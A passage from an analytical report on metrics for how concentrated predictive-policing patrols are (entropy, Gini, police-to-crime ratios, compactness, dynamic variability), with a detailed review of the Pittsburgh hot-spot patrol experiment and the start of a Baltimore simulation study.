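For the mixed program, these three values are 53, 14.4 and 3.9. For the rotating program, all three are 52, because every cell it uses gets the same share of patrols. If a program's effective number drops steeply as $q$ rises, a few cells get a large share of the patrols.

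### The floor and ceiling of entropy

The fixed program never changes its cells, yet its entropy is 1 bit rather than 0. A program that selects $k$ cells per period can select each cell only once in that period, so no cell can have more than $1/k$ of the selections. Entropy is therefore lowest when the program picks the same $k$ cells every time. That minimum is $\log_2 k$, which is 1 bit for two cells a week.

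Entropy reaches its maximum, $\log_2 N$, when a program selects all the cells equally often. For 100 cells, that is 6.64 bits, though the program in the invented city can reach only 6.62 in a year because 104 selections do not divide evenly among 100 cells. If the record is so short that $kT$ is smaller than $N$, the program can't have reached every cell, and the maximum is $\log_2 (kT)$. After four weeks, the program in the invented city has made eight selections, so its entropy can be at most 3 bits.

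Raw entropy values from different cities are therefore not comparable. A city with 1,000 cells that patrols the same ten every week has an entropy of 3.32. A city with 7,200 cells, about as many as Pittsburgh, that patrols the same 72 every week has an entropy of 6.17. Both programs are as concentrated as their coverage allows, yet the second has a higher entropy than the rotating program in the invented city, which spreads its patrols over half of the cells.

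Cell size also affects these measures. If an analyst cuts every cell into four and each cell's share of patrols splits evenly among the four parts, the entropy rises by 2 bits and the effective number of cells quadruples, even though the patrols have not changed.

A simple remedy is to divide the effective number by the number of cells selected in each period:

$$\frac{2^H}{k}$$

The ratio of a program's effective area to the area it covers in one week is 1 for the fixed program, 26 for the rotating program and 7.2 for the mixed one. Dividing the cells into smaller ones doesn't change this ratio. With a long enough record, its maximum is one divided by the coverage, or 50 in the invented city. Two programs still need the same coverage and a similar length of record for a fair comparison.

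Ecologists often divide the entropy by its maximum instead, which gives Pielou's evenness index. For patrols, this leaves out the floor, so the fixed program would score 0.15 when it should score 0. Subtracting the floor first solves the problem:

$$\frac{H - \log_2 k}{\log_2 N - \log_2 k}$$

The fixed program then scores 0, the mixed program about 0.5 and the rotating program 0.83.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues report raw entropy values, which works for their purpose because they compared models on the same city, at the same coverage and over the same three years. But a Pittsburgh model's entropy of 6.38 is hard to interpret without knowing that the minimum there was about 6.2.

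### Repeated targeting

Entropy sums up the city in one number, so a patrol program can score fairly well even if one street stays on its list all year. Measures of repeated targeting track how often the program sends patrols back to the same cells.

One of them is the share of selections that go to frequently selected cells. Choose a threshold $\theta$, such as 50 percent of weeks, and add up the selections of all cells above it:

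$$R_\theta = \frac{\sum_{i:\,n_i/T > \theta} n_i}{\sum_{j} n_j}$$

Fitzpatrick and colleagues report the share of selections that go to cells selected in more than 25, 50 and 75 percent of weeks, and to cells selected in every week. In the fixed program, this share is 100 percent at all four levels. In the rotating program, it is zero at all four, because each cell is on the list in 3.8 percent of weeks. In the mixed program, it is 50 percent at all four, because the permanent cell gets half of the selections.

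Using several thresholds guards against a misleading result at any one of them. In the Pittsburgh comparison, one neural network never kept a cell on its list for the entire study, so its share at the strictest threshold was zero. But 43.6 percent of its selections went to cells that were on the list more than 75 percent of the time.

The percentage is also easy to misread, because a share of selections can differ greatly from a share of cells. In the mixed program, one permanently selected cell receives half of the selections but is only one of the 53 cells used.

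The other measure is the highest share of weeks for any one cell:

$$M = \max_i \frac{n_i}{T}$$

The most frequently listed cell is on the list 100 percent of the time in the fixed and mixed programs and 3.8 percent of the time in the rotating one. This share can't be lower than the program's coverage, here 2 percent, because the average cell is on the list that often. In Pittsburgh, no temporary hot spot got extra patrols in more than 15 percent of weeks, or about eight weeks of the year.

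Of these measures, $M$ is the closest to what people in the most patrolled place experience. However, it depends on a single cell, so it is the same whether a program has one permanent hot spot or 20, while $R_\theta$ separates those cases. $M$ also depends on which weeks are counted. If the schedule takes a cell off the list in some weeks regardless of its score, as Pittsburgh's weekly switch between halves of each zone did, $M$ partly reflects the schedule. Counting only the weeks in which the program could have selected the cell shows how persistently the model selects it.

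### The Gini coefficient

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure income inequality, but it works for anything you can count or add up across places. Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016), in *More Places than Crimes*, recommend it for crime, along with the Lorenz curve it is calculated from. To draw the curve, you rank places from most to least crime and plot the cumulative share of crime against the cumulative share of places. If every place had the same amount of crime, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The Gini coefficient is the area between the curve and that line, divided by the total area above the line.

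For calculation, rank the cells the other way, from fewest to most selections, and let $y_i$ be the share of selections that goes to the cell with rank $i$:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\left(2\sum_{i=1}^{N} i\,y_i - N - 1\right)$$

In the mixed program, 47 cells have no selections, the 52 cells ranked 48 to 99 have one each, and the permanent cell, ranked 100, has 52. The sum of each cell's rank times its share of all selections is 86.75, so the Gini coefficient is $G = (173.5 - 101)/100 = 0.725$. It is 0.98 for the fixed program and 0.48 for the rotating program.

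The Gini also equals the average absolute difference in number of selections between two randomly picked cells, divided by twice the citywide average number of selections per cell.

| | Fixed | Rotating | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footprint | 2% | 52% | 53% |
| Selection entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 5.70 | 3.85 |
| Effective number of cells | 2 | 52 | 14.4 |
| Selections going to cells chosen in more than 75% of weeks | 100% | 0% | 50% |
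| Highest share of weeks for one cell | 100% | 3.8% | 100% |
| Gini coefficient of the year's selections | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

A department that published only its footprint would look most dispersed under the mixed program, but the rotating program is the most dispersed on every other measure in the table.

Entropy and the Gini can rank two programs differently. Suppose a fourth program selects 26 cells four times each. Its entropy is 4.70, so it is more dispersed than the mixed program, but its Gini is 0.74, so it is also slightly more unequal. The permanent cell lowers the mixed program's entropy a lot, while the 74 cells that the fourth program never visits raise the fourth program's Gini. Lee and Eck (2019) found something similar in *Comparing Measures of the Concentration of Crime at Places*, where they applied the Gini, Shannon entropy and two other measures to crime in Cincinnati.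 The measures were interchangeable for some purposes but suggested different readings of the same data for others.

With few places, the Gini stays well below 1 even if one place gets all the patrols. Its maximum is 0.90 with ten places and 0.83 with Pittsburgh's six police zones. Multiplying by $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of places, corrects this. The correction makes almost no difference for thousands of grid cells.

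The opposite problem is more serious. If there are fewer events than places, some places must have none, and the Gini can't be 0 even when the events are as spread out as possible. With five crimes in five of ten places, it is 0.50. Bernasco and Steenbeek correct for this by comparing the actual distribution with the most equal one that the data allow. If there are $c$ crimes in $n$ places, the corrected value is

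$$G' = \max\left(\frac{n}{c},\,1\right)(G - 1) + 1$$

The Hague has 14,375 street segments. From 2007 to 2009, it had 37,121 break-ins, with a Gini coefficient of 0.73, and 7,135 assaults, with a Gini coefficient of 0.86. Correcting for there being fewer assaults than street segments lowered the assault coefficient to 0.72, so assaults had looked more concentrated than break-ins mostly because there were fewer of them.

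Patrol records have the same problem when a program is new. After four weeks in the invented city, a program that has picked eight different cells has a Gini of 0.92 and the fixed program has 0.98, so the two look almost equally concentrated. The correction lowers the scores to 0 for the first program and 0.75 for the fixed one.

Semsar and colleagues calculate the Gini of police numbers across Baltimore's neighborhoods for each simulated day, then average the daily values. In the invented city, this method would give all three programs the same result. In any one week, two cells have patrols and 98 have none, so the weekly Gini is 0.98 and so is its average over the year. Only a Gini of the year's totals distinguishes a program that moves its patrols from one that keeps them in the same cells. The daily figure is still useful for measuring how unequal policing is at a given moment.

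The number of officers also affects the Gini. Semsar and colleagues ran their simulations with 40 officers and with 400. If a city has 200 neighborhoods and sends one officer to each of 40 neighborhoods, the Gini is 0.80, no matter how fairly the city chooses those neighborhoods.

### Comparing police with crime

The measures so far don't depend on how much crime a cell has, so a program that spread patrols over the city's 52 safest cells would score as well as one that spread them over the 52 most dangerous.

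Fitzpatrick and colleagues take their idea of fairness from the health economist Anthony Culyer, who held that people with equal needs should get equal resources and people with greater needs should get more. To check a program against that standard, you need some estimate of need. The police-to-crime ratio uses crime for this purpose:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{area } i\text{'s share of police}}{\text{area } i\text{'s share of crime}}$$

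Semsar and colleagues count an area as over-policed when its ratio is above 1.

The ratio breaks down when an area has no crime, because you can't divide by zero. This happens constantly with small areas or short periods. Semsar and colleagues deal with it by adding a small constant, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), to the number of police and the number of crimes in every neighborhood. With $P_i$ officers and $C_i$ crimes, the ratio they use to compare neighborhoods is

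$$r_i = \frac{P_i + \varepsilon}{C_i + \varepsilon}$$

This version uses counts instead of shares, which matters little because multiplying every ratio by the same number doesn't change their Gini. The choice of $\varepsilon$ matters much more. For a neighborhood with one officer and no crime that day, the ratio is 2 if $\varepsilon$ is 1, 11 if it is 0.1 and 101 if it is 0.01. A few such neighborhoods could therefore dominate the results. Adding up police and crime over several months before dividing would make the ratio far less sensitive to $\varepsilon$.

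The Gini coefficient of these ratios shows how unevenly the city matches police to crime. It can give the opposite answer to the Gini of police numbers. Take four neighborhoods with 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of the crime:

| How the city divides its officers | Gini of police numbers | Gini of police-to-crime ratios |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to crime | 0.38 | 0 |
| 25 percent to each neighborhood | 0 | 0.45 |

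Both Ginis reflect reasonable ideas of equal treatment. The first is low when every neighborhood gets the same amount of policing, and the second, the Gini of ratios, is low when every neighborhood gets the same amount per crime. A low Gini of ratios doesn't show that any neighborhood gets the right amount of policing, since a city with too many officers everywhere could still have equal ratios.

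To compare racial groups, Semsar and colleagues average the ratios separately for Black and White neighborhoods and take the difference. They classify a neighborhood by its largest group, so one with 21 Black, 20 White and 10 Latino residents counts as Black. Averages can hide differences within a group. If two Black neighborhoods have ratios of 0 and 2 and two White neighborhoods both have ratios of 1, the gap is zero, even though one of the Black neighborhoods gets no police.

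### Dispersion over the map and dispersion over time

Researchers use "dispersion" for two largely unrelated properties: how far apart the selected cells are on a single map, and how widely selections are spread over the city's cells by the end of a longer period, such as a year. A program that selected two neighboring cells each week, in a different part of the city each time, would be tightly clustered on every map but very dispersed over the year. If it instead selected the same two cells at opposite ends of the city every week, its selections would be far apart on each map but concentrated over the year.

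Researchers often treat dispersion over time as desirable and dispersion on a single map as a drawback. Fitzpatrick and colleagues want selections to be dispersed over time because this gives more places a share of the protection. Adepeju, Rosser and Cheng (2016), in *Novel evaluation metrics for sparse spatio-temporal point process hotspot predictions*, prefer selected cells to be close together on the map because officers can patrol them more easily. They call this property compactness.

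**Compactness.** An old way to measure it is to divide the area of the hot spots by the length of their boundary. The result is in units of length, however, so it depends on the size of the cells and the city. Adepeju and colleagues prefer the clumpiness index, which landscape ecologists use. It starts from the edges that cells share with their neighbors. Let $g_{11}$ be the number of edges between two selected cells, $g_{12}$ the number between a selected cell and an unselected one, and $c$ the program's coverage. Then $g = g_{11}/(g_{11}+g_{12})$, and for any coverage below 50 percent

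$$\text{clumpiness} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{g - c}{1 - c} & \text{if } g \ge c \\[2ex] \dfrac{g - c}{c} & \text{if } g < c \end{cases}$$

The clumpiness index runs from −1, when no selected cells touch, toward 1, when they form one large block. A random map should score about 0, but only if you count each edge between two selected cells twice, once from each side. If you count each edge once, a random map at 20 percent coverage scores about −0.44. Adepeju and colleagues probably counted edges once, since their random maps for violence and burglary in Camden, a London borough, scored about −0.3. Clumpiness values from different studies may therefore not be comparable, even when the studies give the same formula.

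The index is crude when only two cells are selected, as in the invented city. If the cells touch and neither is on the city's edge, $g$ is 2/8 and the index is 0.23. If they don't touch, the index is −1, whether they are two cells apart or at opposite corners of the city.

*Considerations for developing predictive models of crime* (Joshi, D’Ath and colleagues, 2020) lists another measure, the nearest neighbor index. It is the average distance from each selected cell to the closest other selected cell, divided by the distance expected if the cells were placed at random. That expected distance is about half the square root of the city's area per selected cell. On a 10-by-10 grid with two selected cells, it is 3.5 cell widths, so the index is 0.28 if the cells share a side and 3.6 if they are in opposite corners.

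**Dynamic variability.** Adepeju and colleagues measure change over time by comparing each map with the one before. If $E$ is the number of selected cells that were not on the previous map and $R$ is the number that were, the dynamic variability index is

$$\text{DVI} = \frac{E}{E + R}$$

They calculated it for every pair of consecutive days and averaged the results. The fixed program has a DVI of 0. The mixed program replaces one of its two cells every week, so its DVI is 50 percent.

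The rotating program's DVI depends on the order of its selections. If each pair of cells stays on the list for two weeks in a row, the DVI is 49 percent, almost the same as for the mixed program. If each pair gets one week in the first half of the year and one in the second, it is 100 percent. The footprint, entropy and Gini are the same in both cases because they don't depend on order.

The DVI alone is therefore a poor check on repeated targeting. A program could alternate between two pairs of cells all year and have a DVI of 100 percent, even though its footprint was 4 percent and each of its cells was on the list for half the weeks. Pittsburgh's patrol list would have had a DVI of 100 percent even if the model's predictions had never changed, because no cell could be on the list two weeks in a row.

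Like entropy, the DVI has to be compared with a baseline. If a program picked 20 percent of a city's cells at random every day, its DVI would average 80 percent. The random maps in Camden scored 71 percent for violence but only 23 percent for shoplifting. Adepeju and colleagues drew each map only from cells that had recorded at least one crime of that type, and shoplifting occurs in very few places.

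### Why accuracy belongs next to dispersion

A low DVI has practical advantages, since officers get to know the places they patrol. But Joshi and colleagues point out that if crime does move around, a good model should move its predictions with it and have a higher DVI than a poor one. They recommend reading the index together with the model's accuracy. Entropy should also be read with accuracy, because a program that picked cells at random would have an almost perfect entropy score.

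The usual measures of accuracy are the hit rate, the share of crimes that happen in the selected cells, and the predictive accuracy index, which divides the hit rate by the coverage. If a program selects 2 percent of a city and 10 percent of the crimes happen there, its hit rate is 10 percent and its index is 5. White and Hunt describe the index as the main measure used in practice to judge hot-spot maps.

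Forecast accuracy also affects the police-to-crime ratio. If the selected cells get all of a program's patrols, their combined ratio is one divided by the hit rate, so a model that raised the hit rate from 10 to 20 percent would cut the ratio from 10 to 5 even though all patrols still went to the selected cells. On this definition of over-policing, a department can make its program fairer by improving its forecasts as well as by spreading out its patrols.

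### Selections, assignments and actual patrols

Most of these formulas can be applied to predictions, to the lists officers receive or to the time officers spend in each place, and the results can differ a lot. To measure actual patrols, you count patrols or minutes in each cell instead of selections, and $p_i$ becomes the cell's share of the total. The floor on entropy then disappears. If the fixed program's officers spent 80 percent of their time in one cell and 20 percent in the other, the entropy would be 0.72 bits, below the 1 bit calculated from the list of selections.

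Departments can get this information from patrol logs or from the GPS units in their cars. Dau, Vandeviver and colleagues, in *How Concentrated are Police on Crime?*, used more than 77 million GPS signals that 130 patrol cars in Antwerp, Belgium, sent in 2019, generally one every four seconds. They counted the time between one signal and the next as police presence, left out signals from police stations and headquarters, and matched the rest to the city's 31,000 or so street segments. They then calculated a Gini coefficient and the percentage of segments that together received 25, 50 and 75 percent of all police time. A smaller percentage of segments means patrols are more concentrated, as when a quarter of police time goes to 5 percent of segments rather than 10 percent.

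A footprint measured with GPS data depends heavily on what counts as a visit. In Antwerp, 81 percent of street segments had at least one GPS signal during the year, but a car driving through on its way to a call is enough to produce one. A footprint of patrols needs a minimum length of stay, such as five minutes, and should leave out time spent on emergency calls if the aim is to measure extra patrols. It also needs data on foot patrols. The 130 cars tracked in Antwerp were 38 percent of the police fleet, and their GPS units would have missed any officers patrolling on foot.

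The table below lists what you need to calculate each measure and what it can detect.

| Measure | Data needed | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Footprint | Cells selected in each period | How much of the city the program ever reaches |
| Selection entropy and effective number of cells | Number of selections for every cell, plus $k$, $N$ and $T$ to interpret the value | How evenly selections are spread over the city's cells during the whole record |
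| Share of selections going to cells chosen in more than 25, 50, 75 or 100% of weeks | Number of selections for every cell | How much of the program goes to the same places most of the time |
| Highest share of weeks for one cell | Number of selections for every cell | The most extreme case of repeated targeting |
| Gini coefficient of selections or police numbers | Selections, officers or patrol minutes for every area, including areas with none | How unequal policing is between areas |
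| Police-to-crime ratio | Police and crime for each area | Which areas get more or less policing than their share of crime |
| Gini coefficient of the ratios | Police and crime for each area | How unevenly a city matches police to crime |
| Compactness | Map of the selected cells in one period | Whether the selected cells are close together or scattered |
| Dynamic variability | Maps for consecutive periods | How much the list changes from one period to the next |

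## What did the Pittsburgh experiment find?

Fitzpatrick and colleagues first ran ten forecasting models on old police records to see how much crime each would have predicted and how often it would have picked the same places. Police then patrolled two kinds of forecast hot spot for a year. Patrolled cells had about a quarter less serious violent crime than comparison cells, and officers made almost no arrests on the patrols. But the number of crimes was small, and the schedule kept every place off the patrol list for at least half the year.

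### Choosing a model

The researchers had 206,150 crime reports and about a million 911 calls from 2011 to 2016, according to the Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms, an independent body at the University of Pittsburgh. Their ten models included a moving average, a self-exciting model and neural networks. Each model ranked the city's cells every week, and the researchers compared the rankings with the crimes that followed. Their accuracy score, partial area, is higher when a model's top-ranked cells contain more of the crime. It counts only the small part of the city that police could realistically patrol.

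The moving average had the highest score, 1.31. So the simplest method, which a crime analyst could run in a spreadsheet, forecast serious violence better than the neural networks.

It also picked nearly the same cells every week. Its weekly top 1 percent was about 72 cells, and about 50 of them were on the list every week for three years, accounting for 69.6 percent of its selections. At 45 minutes a day, officers would have spent about 820 hours in each of those 50 cells. The cells in the other 22 places changed slowly. The entropy figure implies that such a cell was typically on the list in about 60 percent of weeks.

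The model that forecasts rises above a cell's usual level spread its picks much more widely. Its entropy was 10.53 bits, against 6.38 for the moving average, and it picked each cell in at most 75 percent of weeks. The table compares both models with the two extremes, a program that always picks the same 72 cells and one that picks every cell equally often.

| | Same 72 cells every week | Moving average | Model that forecasts rises | All cells equally often |
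|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection entropy (bits) | 6.2 | 6.38 | 10.53 | 12.8 |
| Effective number of cells | 72 | 83 | about 1,480 | about 7,200 |
| Effective number divided by cells picked per week | 1 | 1.2 | 20.5 | 100 |
| Position between floor and ceiling | 0 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 1 |

The moving average's dispersion was 3 percent of the way from the floor to the ceiling. By effective number of cells, it was about one-eighteenth as dispersed as the other model. Comparing only the raw figures, 6.38 and 10.53, could make it seem more than half as dispersed.

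The model that forecasts rises spreads its selections because it compares each cell's forecast with that cell's own average. Suppose a nightlife strip averages 0.20 serious violent crimes a week and the model forecasts 0.21, while a side street averages 0.01 and the model forecasts 0.04. The strip is much more dangerous, but the model selects the side street because its forecast rise is larger, 0.03 against 0.01. If two robberies then happen on the side street, its one-year average climbs to about 0.05 a week. A forecast of 0.04 is now below average, so the model no longer selects the street.

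Random picks would also have high entropy, but the field trial shows that the model's picks were better than random. Temporary hot spots that got no extra patrols had about four times as much serious violent crime as the average cell in the city. Chronic hot spots had about 22 times the average, so a department that cared only about catching the most crime would have patrolled no other cells.

### Where the patrols went

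For the trial, the team split the list evenly between chronic and temporary hot spots. According to *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project*, a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, which ran the project with the police, the researchers identified chronic hot spots from the number of serious crimes in previous years and temporary ones with the predictive model.

The trial switched patrols weekly between the two halves of each police zone. Each half had its own three chronic and three temporary hot spots each week, and the half without patrols served as the comparison group.

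This crossover design removes some of the usual problems in judging a patrol program. If one half of a zone has more crime than the other, the difference cancels out over the year, because each half spends as many weeks with patrols as without. The design also handles regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high numbers to fall back by themselves. Police usually pick a hot spot after a bad spell, so crime there would probably fall even without patrols. In Pittsburgh, the comparison cells came from the same models, so crime in them would have had the same natural fall.

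Over the 12 months, chronic hot spots covered 1.8 percent of the city, or about 130 cells, and temporary hot spots covered 9.0 percent, or about 650 cells. The temporary list had 18 places a week, or 936 over the year, so it could have covered at most 13 percent of the city. It covered more than two-thirds of that maximum.

If the same three cells in each half-zone had always ranked highest, the chronic list would have had a footprint of only 36 cells, or 0.5 percent of the city. Its footprint was more than three times that size, probably partly because the list had to include three cells from every half-zone. In a quiet half-zone, the third-ranked cell may have had only one or two serious crimes, so a single robbery in another cell could displace it.

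A place on the list meant quite different amounts of policing over the year:

| | Chronic hot spots | Temporary hot spots |
|---|---|---|
| Cells used during the year | about 130 | about 650 |
| Average weeks of extra patrols per cell | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Average patrols per cell over the year | about 100 | about 17 |
| Average patrol time per cell over the year | about 32 hours | about 6 hours |
| Largest share of weeks for one cell | no more than 50% under the schedule | no more than 15% |

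The averages are calculated from the size of each footprint, the number of patrols per week and the total patrol time, assuming that patrols lasted equally long at both kinds of hot spot. They don't show patrol levels in the chronic cells that people worry about most. A cell listed in every week the schedule allowed would have received about 360 patrols, or 115 hours.

An ordinary program has no reason to switch areas between treatment and control every week, so the test on past data is a better guide to how often it would choose the same cells. In that test, the moving average kept about 50 cells on its list for three years. For temporary hot spots, each cell was eligible in only half of the weeks, so 15 percent of all weeks could be up to 30 percent of a cell's eligible weeks, which is still far from permanent.

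After the trial ended, the program continued across the city until December 2019. If the police then stopped switching between halves, a chronic hot spot could have stayed on the list all year.

### Did the patrols prevent serious violence?

The comparison cells had 95 serious violent crimes over the year and the patrolled cells had 71, a difference of 25.3 percent.

| | Comparison cells | Patrolled cells | Difference | Plausible range of the true effect |
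|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic hot spots | 80 | 61 | −24% | −45% to +6% |
| Temporary hot spots | 15 | 10 | −33% | −70% to +48% |
| All hot spots | 95 | 71 | −25% | −45% to +2% |

The last column is a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated only from the counts, assuming that crimes happen independently. All three intervals include zero, so the counts by themselves don't rule out that the patrols had no effect.

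Fitzpatrick and colleagues used regression models and found the overall reduction statistically significant. A test on the raw totals is less clear. If patrols had no effect, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 95 to 71 about 7 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent cutoff for significance. A test that looks only for a fall in crime gives just under 4 percent, which is below the cutoff. The patrols likely prevented some serious violence, especially since other trials of hot-spot patrols have generally found the same, but how much they prevented is much less certain.

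The evidence that patrols reduced crime at temporary hot spots is weak. There were 10 crimes in the patrolled cells and 15 in the control cells, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 42 percent of the time. The evidence that patrols produced a larger percentage reduction at temporary hot spots than at chronic ones is weaker still. With 12 crimes in the patrolled temporary cells instead of 10, the reduction there would have been 20 percent, which is smaller than the reduction at chronic hot spots. Pittsburgh would have needed to run the same trial for about eight years to have a good chance of confirming a one-third reduction at temporary hot spots.

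Public accounts did not always mention this uncertainty. Carnegie Mellon University announced a 34 percent drop at temporary hot spots and a 24 percent drop at chronic ones. Route Fifty's 2020 news article *One City Rejected a Policing Algorithm* gave 34 percent as the drop at hot spots in general, although that figure came from a difference of five crimes at temporary hot spots.

A randomized trial of predictive policing in Philadelphia had the same difficulty (Ratcliffe, 2020). Its grid cells were so small that it was hard to reach statistical power, the ability to detect a real effect. Patrols in marked cars reduced property crime in that trial. Small cells let a department aim its patrols precisely, but each one has so little crime that it takes years to learn whether the patrols work.

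The two groups differed by 24 crimes, equal to about 1.6 percent of the city's 1,461 serious violent crimes that year. Taken at face value, this means the program prevented one crime for about every 320 hours of patrol. Chronic hot spots accounted for 19 of the 24.

Of the foot and car patrols, only foot patrols had a statistically significant effect on crime. This fits the idea that an officer on foot is more visible and talks to more people than one driving through. But officers decided for themselves whether to get out of the car, so the places and times with foot patrols may have differed in other ways, such as being quieter or feeling safer to the officers. A significant effect for foot patrols and a non-significant one for car patrols also doesn't prove that the two effects differ. In Philadelphia, marked cars did have an effect, although on a different type of crime.

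The researchers found no evidence of displacement, in which offenders move a few streets away when police appear. They found a weakly significant sign of the opposite, with slightly less crime in areas next to the patrolled cells. A trial of this size could produce little more than weak evidence, because if a handful of the 24 missing crimes had moved to nearby streets, the normal variation in crime there would have hidden them.

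Displacement would also make the measured effect too large. The comparison cells were in the other half of the same police zone, so a robbery that moved across the line could have ended up in one of them. It would then count twice, as one crime fewer in the patrolled cells and one more in the comparison cells. But if offenders stayed away from a street for a week or two after the patrols stopped, the street would have less crime during its weeks as a comparison cell, and the trial would understate the patrols' effect. The few patrols that officers made to comparison cells would also make the measured effect slightly too small.

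### Like needs, like resources

Fitzpatrick and colleagues argued for temporary hot spots on grounds of fairness as well as crime prevention. A list of chronic hot spots does badly on Culyer's rule that like needs should get like resources. Someone on a normally quiet street where a gang dispute has just turned violent may be in as much danger this week as someone on a nightlife strip, but a list that ranks places by a year or more of crime will leave out the quiet street. Reserving half of the list for temporary hot spots gives such streets some of the protection and reduces the burden of repeated patrols on people who live in chronic hot spots.

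On average, however, the two kinds of hot spot had different needs. The comparison cells, which show roughly what would have happened without extra patrols, had 80 crimes in chronic hot spots and 15 in temporary ones. Patrolled chronic hot spots got about 12,900 patrols over the year, or about 160 for each crime expected without them. Temporary ones got about 11,300, or about 755 for each expected crime. Temporary hot spots therefore got nearly five times as many patrols per expected crime as chronic ones.

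Splitting patrols in proportion to expected crime would have sent 84 percent of them to chronic hot spots instead of 53 percent. Each chronic hot spot on the list would have had about 22 patrols a week instead of 14. Giving more resources to places with greater needs would therefore have concentrated policing further, while avoiding over-policing meant spreading it out. The even split was a compromise between these two aims, and the data do not show that half and half was the right split.

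Comparing temporary hot spots with the rest of the city makes the fairness argument look stronger. The temporary hot spots had four times as much crime as the average cell, and most would have received no extra patrols under a list limited to chronic hot spots.

Patrolled hot spots also had 39.7 percent fewer African-American and other non-white victims of serious violence than comparison hot spots. Critics of predictive policing often focus on the harm police do in minority neighborhoods, but people there are also harmed when police fail to protect them. The exact percentage is uncertain because it is based on the same small set of crimes. We also can't tell from the victims' race who lived with the extra police presence, and a neighborhood with fewer victims could still have more residents who feel watched.

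### Arrests, stops and residents' views

The main evidence against over-policing is that police made only four arrests in connection with more than 24,000 patrols. Even if all four had happened at chronic hot spots, the rate there would be about one arrest per 3,200 patrols. Carnegie Mellon University gives the total as 20,000 patrols, which would still make arrests very rare. The patrols did not produce the surge in minor arrests that people fear when police concentrate on an area.

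The department had told officers to avoid zero-tolerance enforcement at both kinds of hot spot, so we can't conclude from the low arrest numbers that dispersion prevented over-policing. A program with the same map but different orders could have led to thousands of arrests. Officers also knew that analysts were tracking the patrols, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Arrests cover only part of the researchers' definition of over-policing, which also includes unnecessary police control. The researchers did not report how many people officers stopped, questioned or searched at the hot spots. If officers had stopped one person on every tenth patrol, there would have been about 2,400 stops, and the arrest count could still have been four. They also did not report what residents thought of the patrols, so we don't know how many, if any, were glad to see an officer or felt like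 suspects.

The closest evidence of residents' views comes from meetings that the Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms held in 2020 about government algorithms in general. Forty-seven residents and leaders of local organizations attended two sessions in the Homewood neighborhood, and others joined online. Participants did not want algorithms to lead to "oversaturated policing", and they thought that a place marked as a hot spot should get resources instead of more punishment. They also believed that predictive policing optimizes arrests, but Pittsburgh's models forecast serious violence, and the police told the Task Force that the data excluded traffic stops, arrests and other officer-initiated actions. These meetings can't show how people at the hot spots felt, since the participants chose to attend and may never have seen the patrols.

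### Why the program ended

The project ended in December 2019, and the researchers stopped sending forecasts to the police. Funding for the university's partnership with the city also ran out at the end of that year. In June 2020, during the national protests against police racism, the Task Force wrote to Mayor Bill Peduto and urged him to keep the program suspended. Peduto agreed, writing that he shared its concerns that predictive policing could "exacerbate implicit bias and racial inequities".

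The Task Force objected mostly to the program's secrecy, and did not audit the models or the patrols. It complained that the city had no information about the program on its websites, had not asked residents for their opinion before the program began and, as far as the Task Force knew, had not had any outsider review it. It contrasted this with Allegheny County's algorithm for screening reports of child abuse, which had been through public meetings, an ethical review and two evaluations.

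Several members found the early results compelling and thought the system was probably better than having people choose the places, while others had significant concerns about the data. All agreed that the lack of transparency and public accountability justified the suspension. One member, Alexandra Chouldechova, also co-authored the Bogotá study on unequal crime reporting.

The secrecy left residents little chance of judging whether the patrols were spread fairly. Even the Task Force, which included several data scientists, got the size of the hot spots wrong. Its report repeats a news description of them as "500 sq. ft. areas", but they were squares 500 feet on a side, or 250,000 square feet.

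Carnegie Mellon University defended the project by stressing that the models predicted places, not people, and used no racial, demographic or socioeconomic data. They used only 911 calls and records of crimes with victims. The university also cited the four arrests and the lack of displacement, and said the patrols had cost the police nothing because officers did them in their discretionary time.

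Some of these points are stronger than others. Using crimes with victims weakens the feedback loop, as the urn model shows. Leaving out race does not guarantee equal treatment, because a model can send patrols mostly to minority neighborhoods without any data on who lives there. The patrols also took time that officers could have spent elsewhere. None of these points addressed the Task Force's main complaint, which was that the public had no say.

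Neither side settled whether the patrols were too concentrated. The paper with the entropy and footprint figures was published on November 11, 2020, about five months after the mayor's decision. By then, according to the local news outlet PublicSource, Pittsburgh's city council had voted to require the council's approval before the police could use predictive policing.

Peduto did not reject the idea of finding hot spots, but he suggested that they might need a social worker or an outreach team instead of traditional policing, Route Fifty reported. He said a new city office for community health and safety could manage them. Some residents had proposed something similar at a Task Force meeting that March. Under this approach, residents of a street that got a housing adviser every week for a year would have little reason to complain, and the main fairness worry would be about the streets left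 off the list.

Outside researchers can check only some of the results. Gorr sent the Task Force the experiment data in March 2021, and a replication file is public, but he wrote that the police had not yet given permission to share the historical records behind the prediction models. With the experiment data, researchers could recount the crimes and patrols, but they would need the historical records to recalculate the moving average's entropy or test another model.

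The study also seems to have only one public version. A faculty page at New York University, where Neill works, lists it as a January 2020 article in the *Journal of Quantitative Criminology*, but gives no volume or page numbers, and that date is ten months before the paper appeared online. The study is missing from Neill's own list of selected publications, updated in February 2024, and from the selected list kept by his research group, the Machine Learning for Good Laboratory. The journal most likely never published it, in which case there are no later figures to compare with the ones above.

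## Do prediction models concentrate patrols more than ordinary hot-spot maps?

Prediction models don't consistently concentrate patrols more than ordinary hot-spot maps do. In a simulation of Baltimore, a PredPol-type model usually spread officers more evenly across neighborhoods than hot-spot maps did, although the spread became less even as the simulation went on. In Los Angeles, the same type of model sent officers back to the same blocks far more often than human analysts did. Much of the difference seems to come from how far back a method's data goes and what it forecasts.

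### The Baltimore simulation

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore from January 1, 2019, using the city's real crime records. They compared placing officers with the PredPol formula, a smoothed map of the past month's crime, and a smoothed map of about a year of crime. The one-month map is closer to ordinary hot-spot policing. The one-year map used the same data as PredPol, so any difference between those two comes from the formula.

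Each simulated day, the method places officers in neighborhoods, and the simulation determines which of that day's real crimes enter the records. One officer has a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime in the neighborhood, two officers have a 75 percent chance, and three have an 88 percent chance. The simulation adds the new records to the data that the method uses the next day.

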